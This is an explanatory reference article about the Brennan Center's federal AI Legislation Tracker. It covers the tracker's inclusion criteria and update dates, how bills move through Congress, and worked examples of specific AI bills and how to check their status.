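# The Brennan Center's Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker

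## What the tracker is, who publishes it and how a federal bill moves

The Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker is a list of bills on artificial intelligence (AI) that members of the US Congress have introduced since January 2023. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University (NYU) School of Law, publishes the list on its website. The page has a written introduction followed by two tables of bills, one for the 119th Congress and one for the 118th. Each numbered Congress is a two-year term of the US legislature. The 118th ran from January 2023 to January 2025, and the 119th ends in January 2027.

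The tracker's tables list only federal bills. Longterm Wiki (2026), an online reference work on AI and its governance, wrongly recorded that the tracker covered "all US states". An automated check that the wiki ran in March 2026 found no support for this in the tracker's text, which mentions only bills "introduced by Congress". Readers who need state bills can use Steptoe's *AI Legislative Tracker*, a law firm's list that covers both federal and state legislation.

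Another Longterm Wiki entry, *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*, preserves the tracker's introduction as it stood on March 20, 2026. It begins with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the rapid growth of the AI market since then. The Center collects the bills in one place, with the stated aim of making the public more aware of the many ways lawmakers propose to regulate AI. The tracker is therefore mainly a record of proposals and offers little help to someone who wants to know which AI rules are in force. It lists only bills that pass a nine-part inclusion test, so some bills that mention AI are left out.

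The Center lists the page in its series "Artificial Intelligence and National Security" and links it to the topic of election integrity. In the introduction, the Center describes the tracker as an addition to its research on the risks AI poses to elections and on the discriminatory impact of AI in immigration. The introduction's examples of serious risks are bias, opaque and untested systems, inaccurate information, loss of privacy, and doctored images, video and audio that could sway an election. The examples do not include loss of human control over very capable AI systems, although senators were proposing bills on that subject by September 2026.

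The tracker was in use by September 2024, when the law firm MBHB cited its web address in *Mapping the Rise in State-Level AI Regulation in the US* (2024). The current version, Ruppert (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*, is dated November 9, 2026, which a reader could mistake for the date of first publication.

### The Brennan Center

Former law clerks of Supreme Court Justice William J. Brennan Jr. set up the Center in 1995 in partnership with the law school. They gave it to Brennan as a gift at his 89th birthday celebration, according to NYU Law's *Ginsburg helps celebrate Brennan Center's 10th anniversary*. Brennan served on the Court for 33 years and wrote some of its best-known opinions on voting rights and press freedom. NYU Law's May 2017 profile, *A Powerhouse for Advocacy*, adds that dozens of clerks took part and raised $5 million for an endowment.

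When NYU Law published that profile, its professors made up a third of the Center's board, its students worked at the Center as legal interns, and two of the Center's lawyers took turns teaching a policy advocacy clinic at the school. Outside donors funded the Center's entire $16 million annual budget. The Center has grown since then. In 2017 it had just over 80 employees in New York and Washington. The program for the Brennan Center's *2025 Brennan Legacy Awards Dinner* (2025) lists a staff of 185 and a budget of $62 million.

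Much of the Center's work concerns voting rights, campaign finance and criminal justice. Another program covers civil liberties and national security, and studies how the government can protect the country within constitutional limits. AI is a newer subject that spans these fields, because it can be used to fake a candidate's voice, screen immigrants or pick out military targets.

In all of these areas the Center both studies a problem and campaigns on it. It calls itself "part think tank, part advocacy group", and says it does research, develops policy proposals, and fights for them in legislatures, courts and public debate. Its work on voting rights in 2011 and 2012 is an example. After 19 states had passed laws that made voting harder, the Center published a study estimating that the laws could create barriers for as many as five million people. It then joined other organizations in lawsuits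 against the laws. According to NYU Law, the groups had fended off all of the laws by Election Day 2012.

The Center's AI research follows a similar path, though with less litigation. For *The Business of Military AI* (2026), Amos Toh and Emile Ayoub used defense procurement data to trace where the Pentagon's AI money goes. They estimated that AI-related program costs for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis could exceed $75 billion. They found that even basic facts about the systems the military buys often stay hidden from Congress and the public, and they recommended new checks on how the military buys and uses AI.

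Descriptions of the Center's politics differ. The Brennan Center's *About Us* page calls it "a nonpartisan law and policy institute". InfluenceWatch's *William J. Brennan Center for Justice*, a profile from a website critical of left-leaning advocacy groups, calls it a "self-described 'liberal'" organization that pursues "left-of-center policy priorities". The Center is a 501(c)(3) charity, which means it can't support or oppose candidates for office, and "nonpartisan" is accurate in that sense. But it takes policy positions that most Americans would consider liberal, such as opposing voter ID laws and favoring public funding of elections. Its president, Michael Waldman, wrote speeches for President Bill Clinton, and one of the two chairs of its board, Christine Varney, was once general counsel to the Democratic National Committee. But the Center also gave one of its first Legacy Awards,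 in 2001, to the Republican senator John McCain.

The Center's outlook probably matters little to someone looking up the basic facts of a bill. A bill's number, sponsor and status are public record, and anyone can compare them with Congress.gov, the official website for federal legislation. The outlook could show more in the framing and the choice of bills. The introduction takes a side by describing the need for effective regulation as "apparent" and adding that members of Congress agree. But the inclusion criteria also cover bills that direct the government to use more AI, so the tables are not simply a list of restrictions the Center would like to see.

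### From introduction to law

Every entry in the tables began when a member of Congress introduced a bill. Any member of the House or Senate can do this without the agreement of party leaders or colleagues. The bill then receives a number, which begins with "H.R." in the House and "S." in the Senate. Readers can't tell from the number whether the bill has broad support or is one member's way of drawing attention to an issue.

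The bill next goes to one or more committees that specialize in its subject. A committee can hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send the bill to the full chamber, but more often it does nothing. The chair largely controls the agenda, so a bill can sit in committee for the rest of the Congress without anyone voting against it.

If a committee sends the bill on, the chamber's leaders decide whether and when to hold a vote. A bill needs a simple majority to pass either chamber, but in the Senate it usually takes 60 of the 100 members to end debate before that vote. Both chambers must approve identical text, so they often have to negotiate over two versions. The president can sign the final bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that the president leaves unsigned for ten days, not counting Sundays, becomes law unless Congress has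 adjourned in the meantime.

A tracker of introduced bills can grow quickly without any change in the law. In September 2026, lawmakers introduced a new wave of AI bills, but none of the three prominent Senate proposals listed in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had a date for a vote. These were John Kennedy's kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and Josh Hawley's safety bill. The Senate can move faster when no member objects, but objections are easy to make. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

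A bill also lapses if it has not become law when the Congress ends, even if one chamber has passed it. The remaining bills of the 118th Congress lapsed in January 2025, and those of the 119th will lapse in January 2027 unless they become law first. The tracker therefore needs a separate table for each Congress. Other list makers have also had to start over. Anna Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University, released a list of relevant bills from the 117th Congress in the spring of 2023, and by August she was circulating a new one, *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (2023).

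### One proposal, several bill numbers

Sponsors often reintroduce a lapsed bill in the next Congress, with the same text or a revised version. The reintroduced bill gets a new number and starts over at the first step, however far the earlier version had progressed. The earlier version stays in the record under its old number.

A proposal can also have two numbers within a single Congress. Because both chambers must pass the same text, supporters often introduce matching versions, called companion bills, in the House and the Senate at about the same time. Each chamber's committees can then start work without waiting for the other's, and the proposal has a sponsor to argue for it in both. Only one of the two bills needs to reach the president, so the other's record may show no action after committee referral even though Congress has passed the proposal.

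The Algorithmic Accountability Act has been through both processes. Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke first introduced it in April 2019, with H.R. 2231 as the House version. *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning* (2021) summarizes the bill as requiring large companies to assess the effects of their automated decision systems, with attention to bias. The same three lawmakers reintroduced it in 2022 and September 2023. Axios (2023) described the 2023 bill as "first introduced last year", which overlooks the 2019 version. Such mistakes are easy to make because each filing has a new number and a new year in its title. The 2023 version covered automated decisions in areas such as housing, credit and education, and would have required the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to put companies' assessments in a public repository. Steptoe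 lists its companion bills as H.R. 5628 and S. 2892.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act has six bill numbers across those three Congresses but is one policy idea with revisions, so the correct count depends on whether one is counting bills or policy ideas.

A proposal can also become law as part of another bill, under that bill's number. Congress passes a few very large bills it considers essential, and members try to add their own proposals to them. The annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and authorizes spending for the military, is a favorite choice because Congress has passed one every year since the early 1960s. It may be the best chance for a sponsor whose bill is stuck in committee.

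The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 took this route. It was meant to coordinate AI research across federal agencies, with a new White House office overseeing the work. House members introduced it as H.R. 6216 in March 2020, but it never became law under that number. Congress instead put a version of the text into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. President Donald Trump vetoed the defense act for reasons unrelated to AI research, and both chambers voted to override. The AI provisions took effect with the rest of the act on January 1, 2021. Two days later the 116th Congress ended and H.R. 6216 lapsed, though much of its content was already federal law. A bill is enacted if it becomes law on its own or if its text becomes law inside a larger bill, and a search by bill number alone can miss the second case.

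## Which bills are included and how they are sorted

Each bill in the tracker would do at least one of nine things "at its core", according to the tracker's introduction, which Longterm Wiki copied on March 20, 2026. The table below lists these selection criteria in the tracker's order, with shortened names. The explanations in the right-hand column are not the Center's wording.

| Criterion | What a provision of this kind does |
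|---|---|
| Use of AI | Bans or limits certain uses of AI, or clarifies which uses the law allows |
| Evaluations | Makes a developer or user test an AI system or assess its effects |
| Transparency, notice and labeling | Makes someone disclose that they use AI, explain how it works or mark what it produces |
| Oversight | Creates a regulator for AI, or gives the job to an existing agency or official |
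| Consumer liability | Makes companies legally responsible when their AI harms consumers, for instance by letting consumers sue |
| Government studies | Orders an agency, commission or task force to investigate AI and report back |
| Underlying data | Limits the data that developers may use to build AI, or sets conditions for it |
| Procurement | Changes the rules under which agencies buy AI |
| Government use | Tells agencies to start using AI or to use more of it |

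A bill needs to meet only one criterion to be included, but many meet more than one. The 2023 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, for example, fits both evaluations and transparency. It would have required companies to assess their automated decision systems and send summary reports to the Federal Trade Commission, which would have published a limited part of their contents. Because of this overlap, adding up the number of bills under each criterion gives a total larger than the number of bills.

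The criteria apply to bills in any field, including elections, health care and policing. A bill that orders a government study qualifies whether it concerns AI in hospitals or AI in weapons. The listed bills already covered varied subjects in September 2024, when MIT Technology Review analyzed more than 120 of them with the Center's help. The analysis, republished by Government Technology as *More Than 120 AI Bills Currently Processing in Congress*, mentions three bills on AI robocalls, two on biological risks and one to stop AI from launching a nuclear weapon on its own. The tracker's introduction and the Center's related research emphasize elections, discrimination and security, but a bill doesn't have to concern those subjects to be included.

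The test also does not depend on how strict a bill is. The tables include both a nationwide ban and a one-year study. They also include bills that tell agencies to use more AI, some of which would restrict nobody. Government Technology's description of the whole list as bills "related to regulating artificial intelligence" is therefore a little loose.

Some AI bills, such as one that only funds AI research or worker training, seem to meet none of the nine criteria. Yet the 2024 analysis included a bill to improve knowledge of AI in public schools, which is hard to match to any criterion. That bill may have had other provisions that qualified, or the Center may read its criteria generously. It is therefore harder to predict from the criteria whether a bill will be left out than to explain its absence afterward.

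### What "at its core" leaves out

Many bills mention AI only in passing. A bill on farm subsidies, for example, might list AI among a dozen technologies that a grant can pay for. The tracker's "at its core" criterion excludes such bills, so a search of Congress.gov for "artificial intelligence" will usually return more bills than the tracker lists.

The law firm Mintz also had to decide which bills to include in its own federal tracker. In *Announcing the Mintz Federal AI Legislation Tracker*, Mintz (2023) reported that over 100 bills in the 118th Congress mentioned AI. The firm kept those that "primarily concern AI regulation" and any that would set up significant AI rules, policies or programs. The Brennan Center's test has no equivalent of this second criterion, which can admit a bill that is mostly about something else if its AI provisions are important.

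This matters most for very large bills. The annual defense authorization act often contains sections on AI, some of which order studies or change how the military buys software. But the act as a whole is about military policy, so a literal reading of the test would exclude it. Readers looking for AI provisions that Congress has enacted may therefore need to search the defense acts separately.

The test sets no minimum for how much of a bill has to concern AI, so someone at the Center has to judge the close cases. The test has an endnote, which is the first place to look in a dispute over whether a particular bill belongs.

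### Labels and columns in the tables

The tables are split by Congress. It is unclear which other columns they have or whether they label each bill with the criteria it met, because Longterm Wiki's copy ends before the tables begin. In the copied text, the nine criteria appear only as grounds for listing a bill.

For the 2024 analysis, MIT Technology Review's reporters grouped the bills by the topics "specified by Congress", meaning the official subject labels, rather than by the Center's nine criteria. This is weak evidence that the tables had no labels of the Center's own at the time, since the reporters might have preferred official labels anyway. Other trackers do classify each entry, including the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, which has a column for the classification.

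For now, a reader who wants every labeling bill or every study bill will need to read the bills and sort them by hand, because titles don't reliably show what a bill does.

### Five bills tested against the criteria

The five bills below are all from the 119th Congress. The sorting is an illustration based on their texts, not the Center's own classification, and the tracker may not list all five.

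The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act is the easiest bill to categorize. Senator Amy Klobuchar and four colleagues from both parties introduced it as S. 1213 on March 31, 2025. It would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. Deceptive material must seem authentic and give a reasonable person a false impression of what someone said or did. Satire and parody are exempt, as are news outlets that tell their audience the material is false or of doubtful authenticity.

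The bill restricts the use of AI and probably meets no other criterion on the list. The liability criterion is about protecting consumers, whereas this bill would let candidates sue for damages. News outlets would have to make a disclosure only to qualify for their exemption, which is not a general labeling duty.

The Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act, or REAL Act, meets several criteria. Representatives Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 6571 on December 10, 2025. It would stop federal officials, including the president and vice president, from releasing content made or altered with generative AI unless it carries a disclaimer. The disclaimer would have to explain briefly, in plain language, how the content was made and with what technology. Routine text would be exempt if agency staff review it before publication, as would posts on personal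 accounts that are unrelated to official duties.

The REAL Act clearly fits the labeling criterion. It arguably also restricts the use of AI, because officials could not publish unlabeled AI images or video. But the trade publication FedScoop reports that the bill "isn't looking to restrict government AI use" and targets only content without labels or human oversight. Both readings are reasonable, because the bill lets officials create anything with AI and regulates only what they release.

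Two more criteria might also fit, but less well. The REAL Act would require the White House and every agency to publish a yearly audit of their compliance. This could count as evaluating how the government uses AI, but the audits would check whether officials followed the disclaimer rule and wouldn't have to test any AI system. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, would write the detailed rules on disclaimers, which gives it some oversight of AI, but only in one kind of government publication. The procurement criterion doesn't fit, because the act lets agencies end contracts as a penalty for breaking the rule but doesn't change how they choose or buy AI.

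Representative Brittany Pettersen and five colleagues introduced the Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act (H.R. 1734) on February 27, 2025, to create a task force on AI in financial services. The treasury secretary would chair it, and the heads of six other financial agencies, including the Federal Reserve, would sit on it or send someone in their place. The bill contains no ban or new penalty, but a reader could easily misfile it because its title suggests one.

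The task force would have one year to report to Congress on how banks and credit unions protect customers from AI fraud. The report would also have to define terms such as "deep fakes", list best practices and recommend legislation. The task force would shut down 90 days after its final report. It would have no power to give orders to banks, so it doesn't count as a regulator under the oversight criterion, and the bill qualifies only as a government study. Someone counting deepfake bans by title would wrongly include this bill.

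The Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act, or TRAIN Act, almost certainly belongs in the tables but is harder to sort. It addresses a problem for writers, musicians and other copyright owners, who often can't tell whether a company has used their work to train an AI model. House members introduced it as H.R. 7209 on January 22, 2026, six months after senators introduced a companion bill, S. 2455.

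The House sponsor's draft of December 4, 2025, would let a copyright owner ask the clerk of a federal district court for a subpoena if the owner believed in good faith that a developer had used their work. The owner would have to swear that they wanted the records only to protect their rights. If the paperwork was in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena without a judge first deciding whether the suspicion was well founded. The developer would have to hand over copies of the owner's works that it had used, or records identifying them. If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that it had copied the work, though the developer could try to prove otherwise.

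The bill meets the transparency criterion, even though the disclosure would go to one owner, who would have to keep it confidential. It is less clear whether the bill meets the underlying data criterion. It wouldn't restrict data, because developers could still train on any work as far as the bill is concerned, but the criterion also covers "requirements for the data", and a duty to disclose the contents of a training set might count as one. The bill qualifies either way, but the answer would change a count of data bills.

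The Consumer Safety Technology Act is the borderline case. The House passed it on July 14, 2025, and H.R. 1770 went to the Senate the next day. It has three parts, and only one of them concerns AI. That part gives the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that handles dangerous products, a year to start a pilot program using AI. The Commission would have to use AI for at least one of four tasks:

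- tracking injury trends
- identifying product hazards
- watching stores and websites for recalled products
- spotting imports that it should keep out of the country

The Commission would later report on how much AI had helped. This is a good match for the government use criterion.

The other two parts do not mention AI. One orders the Commerce Department to study how blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, could protect consumers. The other orders the Federal Trade Commission to report on deceptive practices in the sale of digital tokens. Two of the bill's three parts are therefore about blockchain, but the AI program comes first and is the only part that would have an agency try something new instead of only writing a report.

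The case for including the bill seems stronger, because a pilot program is more than a passing mention and would easily qualify as a separate bill. But a compiler who judged the bill by its main subject could reasonably leave it out. Two careful people could apply the test to the same bills and produce slightly different lists.

### What the tracker does not cover

The tracker lists only bills in Congress, so it leaves out most government action on AI. The largest gap is state legislation. A report from Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School counts 888 state AI bills from 2019 to 2024, several of which became law.

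The tables also leave out executive orders because they are not bills. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A bill to write such an order into law, or to repeal one, could be included.

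The tracker excludes agency rules and rulings for the same reason. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone and broadcast services, ruled that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. Someone who read only the tracker's robocall bills that year could have concluded that AI-voiced robocalls were still unregulated.

The tracker also omits bills from before January 2023, even those that closely resemble later ones, so it can't show the full history of older proposals. For example, its tables leave out the 2019 and 2022 versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

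## How current the tracker is and how to check a bill

The tracker's table for the 119th Congress has an as-of date, up to which the Center presents the table as complete. Longterm Wiki's *Brennan Center for Justice* (2026) reports that automated checks on March 25 and March 31, 2026, still found a date of September 26, 2025, when the table was six months old. Longterm Wiki repeated one check on April 30, but only the older note from March 25 mentions the September date, so the Center could have updated the table in between.

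The current version of the page, by Ruppert, has a publication date of November 9, 2026, but the tables may not be complete to that day. An editor can republish a web page after fixing a typo or rewriting the introduction, without adding any bills. The Center may well have updated the tables at the same time, but readers can confirm this only from the as-of date. Anyone who cites the tracker should therefore give the as-of date of the table they used.

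People who cited the list provide evidence of earlier updates. Byrd (2024) reported in *A+AI*, a paper on AI's threats to society, that the tracker listed about 95 bills as of May 31, 2024. Byrd opened the page on June 3, when it named Emile Ayoub as its author. By September 2024 the list had more than 120 bills, according to the analysis that Government Technology republished. The introduction that Longterm Wiki copied in March 2026 gives a total of over 150 for the 118th Congress. The Center must have added bills at least twice after June 2024, but the exact dates are unknown.

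The introduction gives no update schedule, and these dates are too few to work one out. If May 31, 2024 was the tracker's own as-of date, the list was three days old when Byrd used it, compared with six months old in March 2026. The Center could have updated the tables once or many times in the more than 13 months between September 26, 2025 and November 9, 2026.

Some other trackers do give an update schedule. American Action Forum promises an update every two weeks, based on Congress.gov. But a tracker can be out of date even if its publisher promises updates. In June 2025, Mintz's *AI Legislation* was labeled "regularly updated" but still covered only the 118th Congress, which had ended five months earlier.

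### What a six-month gap can hide

The Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act (S. 3495) is an example of a bill that readers could miss because of a gap in the tracker. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, introduced it on December 16, 2025. The bill would ban the use of AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker Jan 2026* (2026). It would also require callers and senders of text messages to disclose when they use AI to emulate a human.

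S. 3495 probably qualifies for the tracker on two grounds, as a restriction on the use of AI and as a disclosure rule. But it was introduced after September 26, 2025, and the table was complete only to that date. Someone who looked for the bill there in late March 2026, more than three months after its introduction, might have wrongly concluded that the Center had rejected it or that no such bill existed.

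The same gap affects the REAL Act, which House members introduced six days before S. 3495. It also affects the TRAIN Act, whose Senate version dates from July 2025 and House version from January 2026. A table complete to September could include only the Senate version, which would make the proposal look as if it had no support in the House.

The list can grow quickly. It gained about 25 bills in under four months between the end of May and September 2024. According to Stanciuc, John Kennedy planned to introduce the kill switch bill on September 16, 2026, during that month's wave of AI bills, so a table complete to the end of August would have missed it. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted "dozens" of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. That figure covers more than one month's bills and includes some meant to help the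 industry grow, so it doesn't measure how many the tracker should have added that month.

Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) can help fill gaps. Its pages are dated August 3, 2026, so it's easy to tell which bills are too new for it. Steptoe chooses bills by its own rules, however, so a bill it lists that isn't in the Brennan Center's tables wasn't necessarily overlooked.

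### How to check a bill

The tracker is a good place to find a bill, but Congress.gov is the place to confirm what happened to it. The following order avoids most mistakes:

1. **Read the as-of date of the table.** If the bill is newer than that date, its absence means nothing. If it is older, the Center may have judged that it fails the inclusion test, or may have missed it.
2. **Note the Congress and the bill number together.** Numbering starts over every two years, so "H.R. 1694" alone could refer to many different bills.
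3. **Open the bill on Congress.gov.** Select the right Congress before searching for the number. The text of a new bill can take a few days to appear.
4. **Read the latest action and the related bills.** The latest action shows how far the bill has come. The list of related bills can reveal a companion bill that has gone further, but it covers only the same Congress. To find an earlier or later filing, search by title or sponsor.
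5. **Search for the text in larger enacted bills.** Choose a distinctive phrase from the bill's main section and limit the search to legislation that became law. The bill's title is a poor search term because drafters often drop it when they move the text into another bill.

The last step takes the most work, and many bills don't need it. It matters mainly when someone claims that a proposal failed.

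### The AI Accountability Act

The AI Accountability Act is an example of a bill whose older version got further. Representatives Josh Harder and Robin Kelly, both Democrats, introduced it as H.R. 3369 in the 118th Congress on May 16, 2023 (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act*, 2023). It would have ordered a Commerce Department official to study AI systems and hold public meetings, but it would not have held any company accountable.

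ProPublica's *H.R.3369* shows that a subcommittee sent an amended version of H.R. 3369 to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 12, 2023. The full committee approved it 50 to 0 on July 27. On October 25 the committee formally reported the bill to the House, which placed it on the Union Calendar, a list of bills ready for debate. ProPublica shows no major action after that, and the bill lapsed in January 2025.

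The committee also replaced the text Harder introduced in May with its own version. Readers can find what the committee approved in the October 25 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Accountability Act* (2023).

Harder and Kelly reintroduced the proposal as H.R. 1694 on February 27, 2025. The official statement of purpose in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2025) is identical to the earlier bill's. The bill would give the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department's telecom agency, 18 months to study how to audit and certify AI systems and hold them accountable. It went to the same committee the day it was introduced, and that referral was still its latest action on June 15, 2026, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 1694* (2026).

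The claim that "the AI Accountability Act passed committee unanimously" is therefore true of H.R. 3369 but not of H.R. 1694. You wouldn't catch a mix-up between the two from Congress.gov's list of related bills, because they are from different Congresses. LegiPlex's *Us Congress House Bill HB1694* links them under "Previously Filed As" and shows no companion bill in the Senate.

Both versions should be in the tracker, one in each table, because they direct the government to study AI and predate the tracker's September 2025 as-of date. The final step would be to search enacted laws for a phrase such as "accountability measures for artificial intelligence systems", because members of Congress can easily add an order for a study to a larger bill.

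### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a rarer case because it became law as a standalone bill. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Senator Ted Cruz introduced it as S. 146 on January 16, 2025. The Senate passed it without objection on February 13, and the House passed it 409 to 2 on April 28. President Trump signed it into law as Public Law 119-12 on May 19.

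It is unclear whether the tracker lists the act, because Longterm Wiki's copy stops before the tables. If the act is missing, the inclusion test could explain why, but the as-of date of September 26, 2025 could not, since Trump signed the act four months earlier. The ban on publishing AI fakes restricts a use of AI, which is a good reason to include the act. But the act also covers real photographs, so someone could reasonably decide that it is mainly about image abuse, not AI. The tracker seems more likely than not to include it, because the Center seems to read its criteria broadly.

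A reader should look for both S. 146 and its House companion, H.R. 633, in the 119th Congress table. Only the Senate bill became law, so the latest action on H.R. 633 could wrongly suggest that the proposal failed.

### Did no AI bill become law in the 118th Congress?

The tracker's introduction counts over 150 AI bills in the 118th Congress and states that "None of these bills were passed into law." That statement covers only the bills in the count. Congress did make some law on AI in those two years, as part of the annual defense acts.

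The defense act for fiscal year 2024 came first, and Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023) described its AI provisions as the only new AI policy Congress passed that year. Lenhart's *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* (2024) noted that one provision, section 1543, set up a competition for technology that detects and watermarks the output of generative AI.

The defense act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024, went further. According to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024), it established an Artificial Intelligence Security Center within the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency. It also required a pilot program for AI software in military shipyards, depots and factories. The act left out other proposals, including one to authorize the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a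 plan to give researchers access to computing power and data.

These provisions don't contradict the tracker's sentence, because "these bills" means the bills on its list, and the defense acts would not meet the "at its core" test. The sentence is probably true if it means that no listed bill became law under its own number. Byrd's account from 2024 is consistent with this. By then, the DEFIANCE Act (S. 3696) had passed the Senate and a few other AI bills had left committee, but none had become law. The Senate passed an earlier TAKE IT DOWN Act (S. 4569) in December 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before the Congress ended.

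The sentence is less reliable as a claim about policy ideas, because a defense act could have included text from a listed bill. Ruling that out would require comparing the 150 or so bills with both defense acts and the other large laws of those two years. The endnote at the end of the paragraph containing the claim is worth reading before quoting it. A safer wording is that none of the listed bills became law on its own, although Congress enacted AI provisions in defense acts.

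### What changes in January 2027

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and pending bills such as H.R. 1694 and S. 3495 will then lapse. But if both chambers pass a bill in the last days, the president can still sign it into law shortly afterward.

Stalled proposals can also become law late in the year as part of the defense act, which Congress finished in December in 2023, 2024 and 2025. A table last updated in November can therefore be out of date by January, so the fifth step of the check is worth repeating then.

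Congress.gov continues to show a lapsed bill's latest action instead of a notice that the bill has died. H.R. 3369 is still listed on the Union Calendar, so it could seem to be waiting for a vote. The only reliable sign that a bill has lapsed is the number of the Congress it belongs to.

Sponsors can then introduce new bills in the 120th Congress. The TRAIN Act's sponsors introduced a new bill after an earlier version expired with the 118th Congress, according to The Fashion Law's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

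## How the tracker's counts have been used and what they can show

In the fullest known use of the tracker, MIT Technology Review analyzed the sponsors and subjects of more than 120 AI bills in September 2024. The 118th Congress had almost four months left, so the results may not hold for its full two-year term.

Democrats sponsored two-thirds of the bills, or about 80. The copy of the analysis in Government Technology also gives the share of bills on each of seven topics. The table converts these shares into approximate numbers of bills, assuming a list of exactly 120.

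| Policy area | Share | Approximate number of bills |
|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and communications | 28% | 34 |
| Commerce | 22% | 26 |
| Government operations | 18% | 22 |
| National security | 9% | 11 |
| Labor and employment | 2% | 2 |
| Environmental protection | 1% | 1 |
| Civil rights, civil liberties and minority issues | 1% | 1 |
| All other areas (the remainder) | 19% | 23 |

### What the topic shares measure

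The topics are the policy areas that staff at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) assign to bills on Congress.gov. Each bill gets only one, based on its main subject, so the shares can be added without counting any bill twice, but they leave out secondary subjects. A bill against discrimination by automated hiring or pricing software could reasonably be filed under commerce, and it would then not count toward the civil rights figure. More than one bill in 120 may therefore have dealt with discrimination. CRS staff also attach narrower subject terms to many bills, and these are a better starting point for finding bills on discrimination.

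The smallest shares also represent very few bills. In a list of 120, 1% is a single bill, so the civil rights share would have doubled if CRS staff had assigned one more bill to that category.

The article's interviews are better evidence that some lawmakers were avoiding the subject. Heather Vaughan, a spokeswoman for the Republican-controlled House science committee, said of bias in AI models, "None of our bills are addressing that." In the Senate, Ted Cruz added an amendment in July 2024 to prohibit action to ensure "inclusivity and equity" in how developers design AI. Zoe Lofgren, the House science committee's lead Democrat, objected that Congress shouldn't tolerate discrimination by AI systems, whether overt or unintentional. This shows reluctance in one committee and on one amendment, regardless of how many civil rights bills the table lists.

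The shares also can't show how many bills concern deepfakes. Deepfakes have no policy area of their own, so bills on them can end up under crime, commerce or government operations. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World sorted bills by its own topics, and its *List of AI bills before Congress* (2024) counted 11 on deepfakes among 41, more than a quarter.

### What the party split measures

The two-thirds figure is good evidence that Democrats were proposing more AI bills than Republicans. It is weaker evidence about which party supported them, because a bill has only one lead sponsor but can have cosponsors from both parties. Of the 41 bills in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's list, 28 had a Democratic sponsor or cosponsor and 16 had a Republican one, so at least three had backers from both parties.

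The number of bills a party introduces also doesn't show what Congress is likely to pass. When the analysis appeared, committees had recently approved 14 AI bills, five in the Senate Commerce Committee and nine in the House science committee. Vaughan said the House committee had picked narrow bills that might avoid large ideological fights, and that Republicans generally don't support mandates. Several of the approved bills were about education, research computing or voluntary guidelines. In a count, a bill for voluntary guidelines has the same weight as the bill to stop AI from launching a nuclear weapon.

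The analysis therefore supports the modest claim that members of Congress had introduced AI bills on many subjects by September 2024, and that CRS staff filed these bills most often under technology, commerce or government operations. This indicates which subjects had members' attention, but not how strongly members felt about them, since introducing a bill requires little of them.

### The figure of over 150 bills

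*Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, a Virginia Commonwealth University report by Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, also cites the tracker for the statement that members of Congress introduced over 150 AI-related bills in 2023 and 2024. The report lists what the bills would do, in terms close to the tracker's criteria, and adds that none passed.

The figure matches the tracker, but "AI-related" is broader than the tracker's inclusion test, so a reader could mistake the total for a count of every bill that mentions AI. The paper also says the lack of new laws reflects "the contentious nature of these debates". That may be partly true, but the tracker's total doesn't distinguish bills that died in a dispute from bills that committees never took up.

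The report is mainly about the states. It counts 888 state bills over six years, including 132 in 2023 and 470 in 2024. The 602 bills from those two years are a better match for the 150 federal bills than the full 888, but the comparison is still rough because the state numbers come from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which chooses its bills differently.

### How other lists sort their bills

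Several other lists have features the tracker may lack. Mintz sorted its selection of bills from the 118th Congress into nine broad categories, which differ from the Brennan Center's nine criteria. Readers can filter Mintz's list by category or chamber, and one column names comparable bills. The category totals can add up to more than the number of bills because a bill can have two categories. The Stop Spying Bosses Act, for example, is under both employment and privacy.

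American Action Forum sorts bills into five categories based on what they are meant to achieve. It also notes how agencies would carry out each bill, who would enforce it and whether it provides money. These notes help readers judge how strong a bill is, but the category names can mislead. For example, the AI for Secure Networks Act is under "Mitigating Harms", although it would only have the Commerce Department study how AI affects the security of telecommunications networks. In the Brennan Center's terms, it would be a government study.

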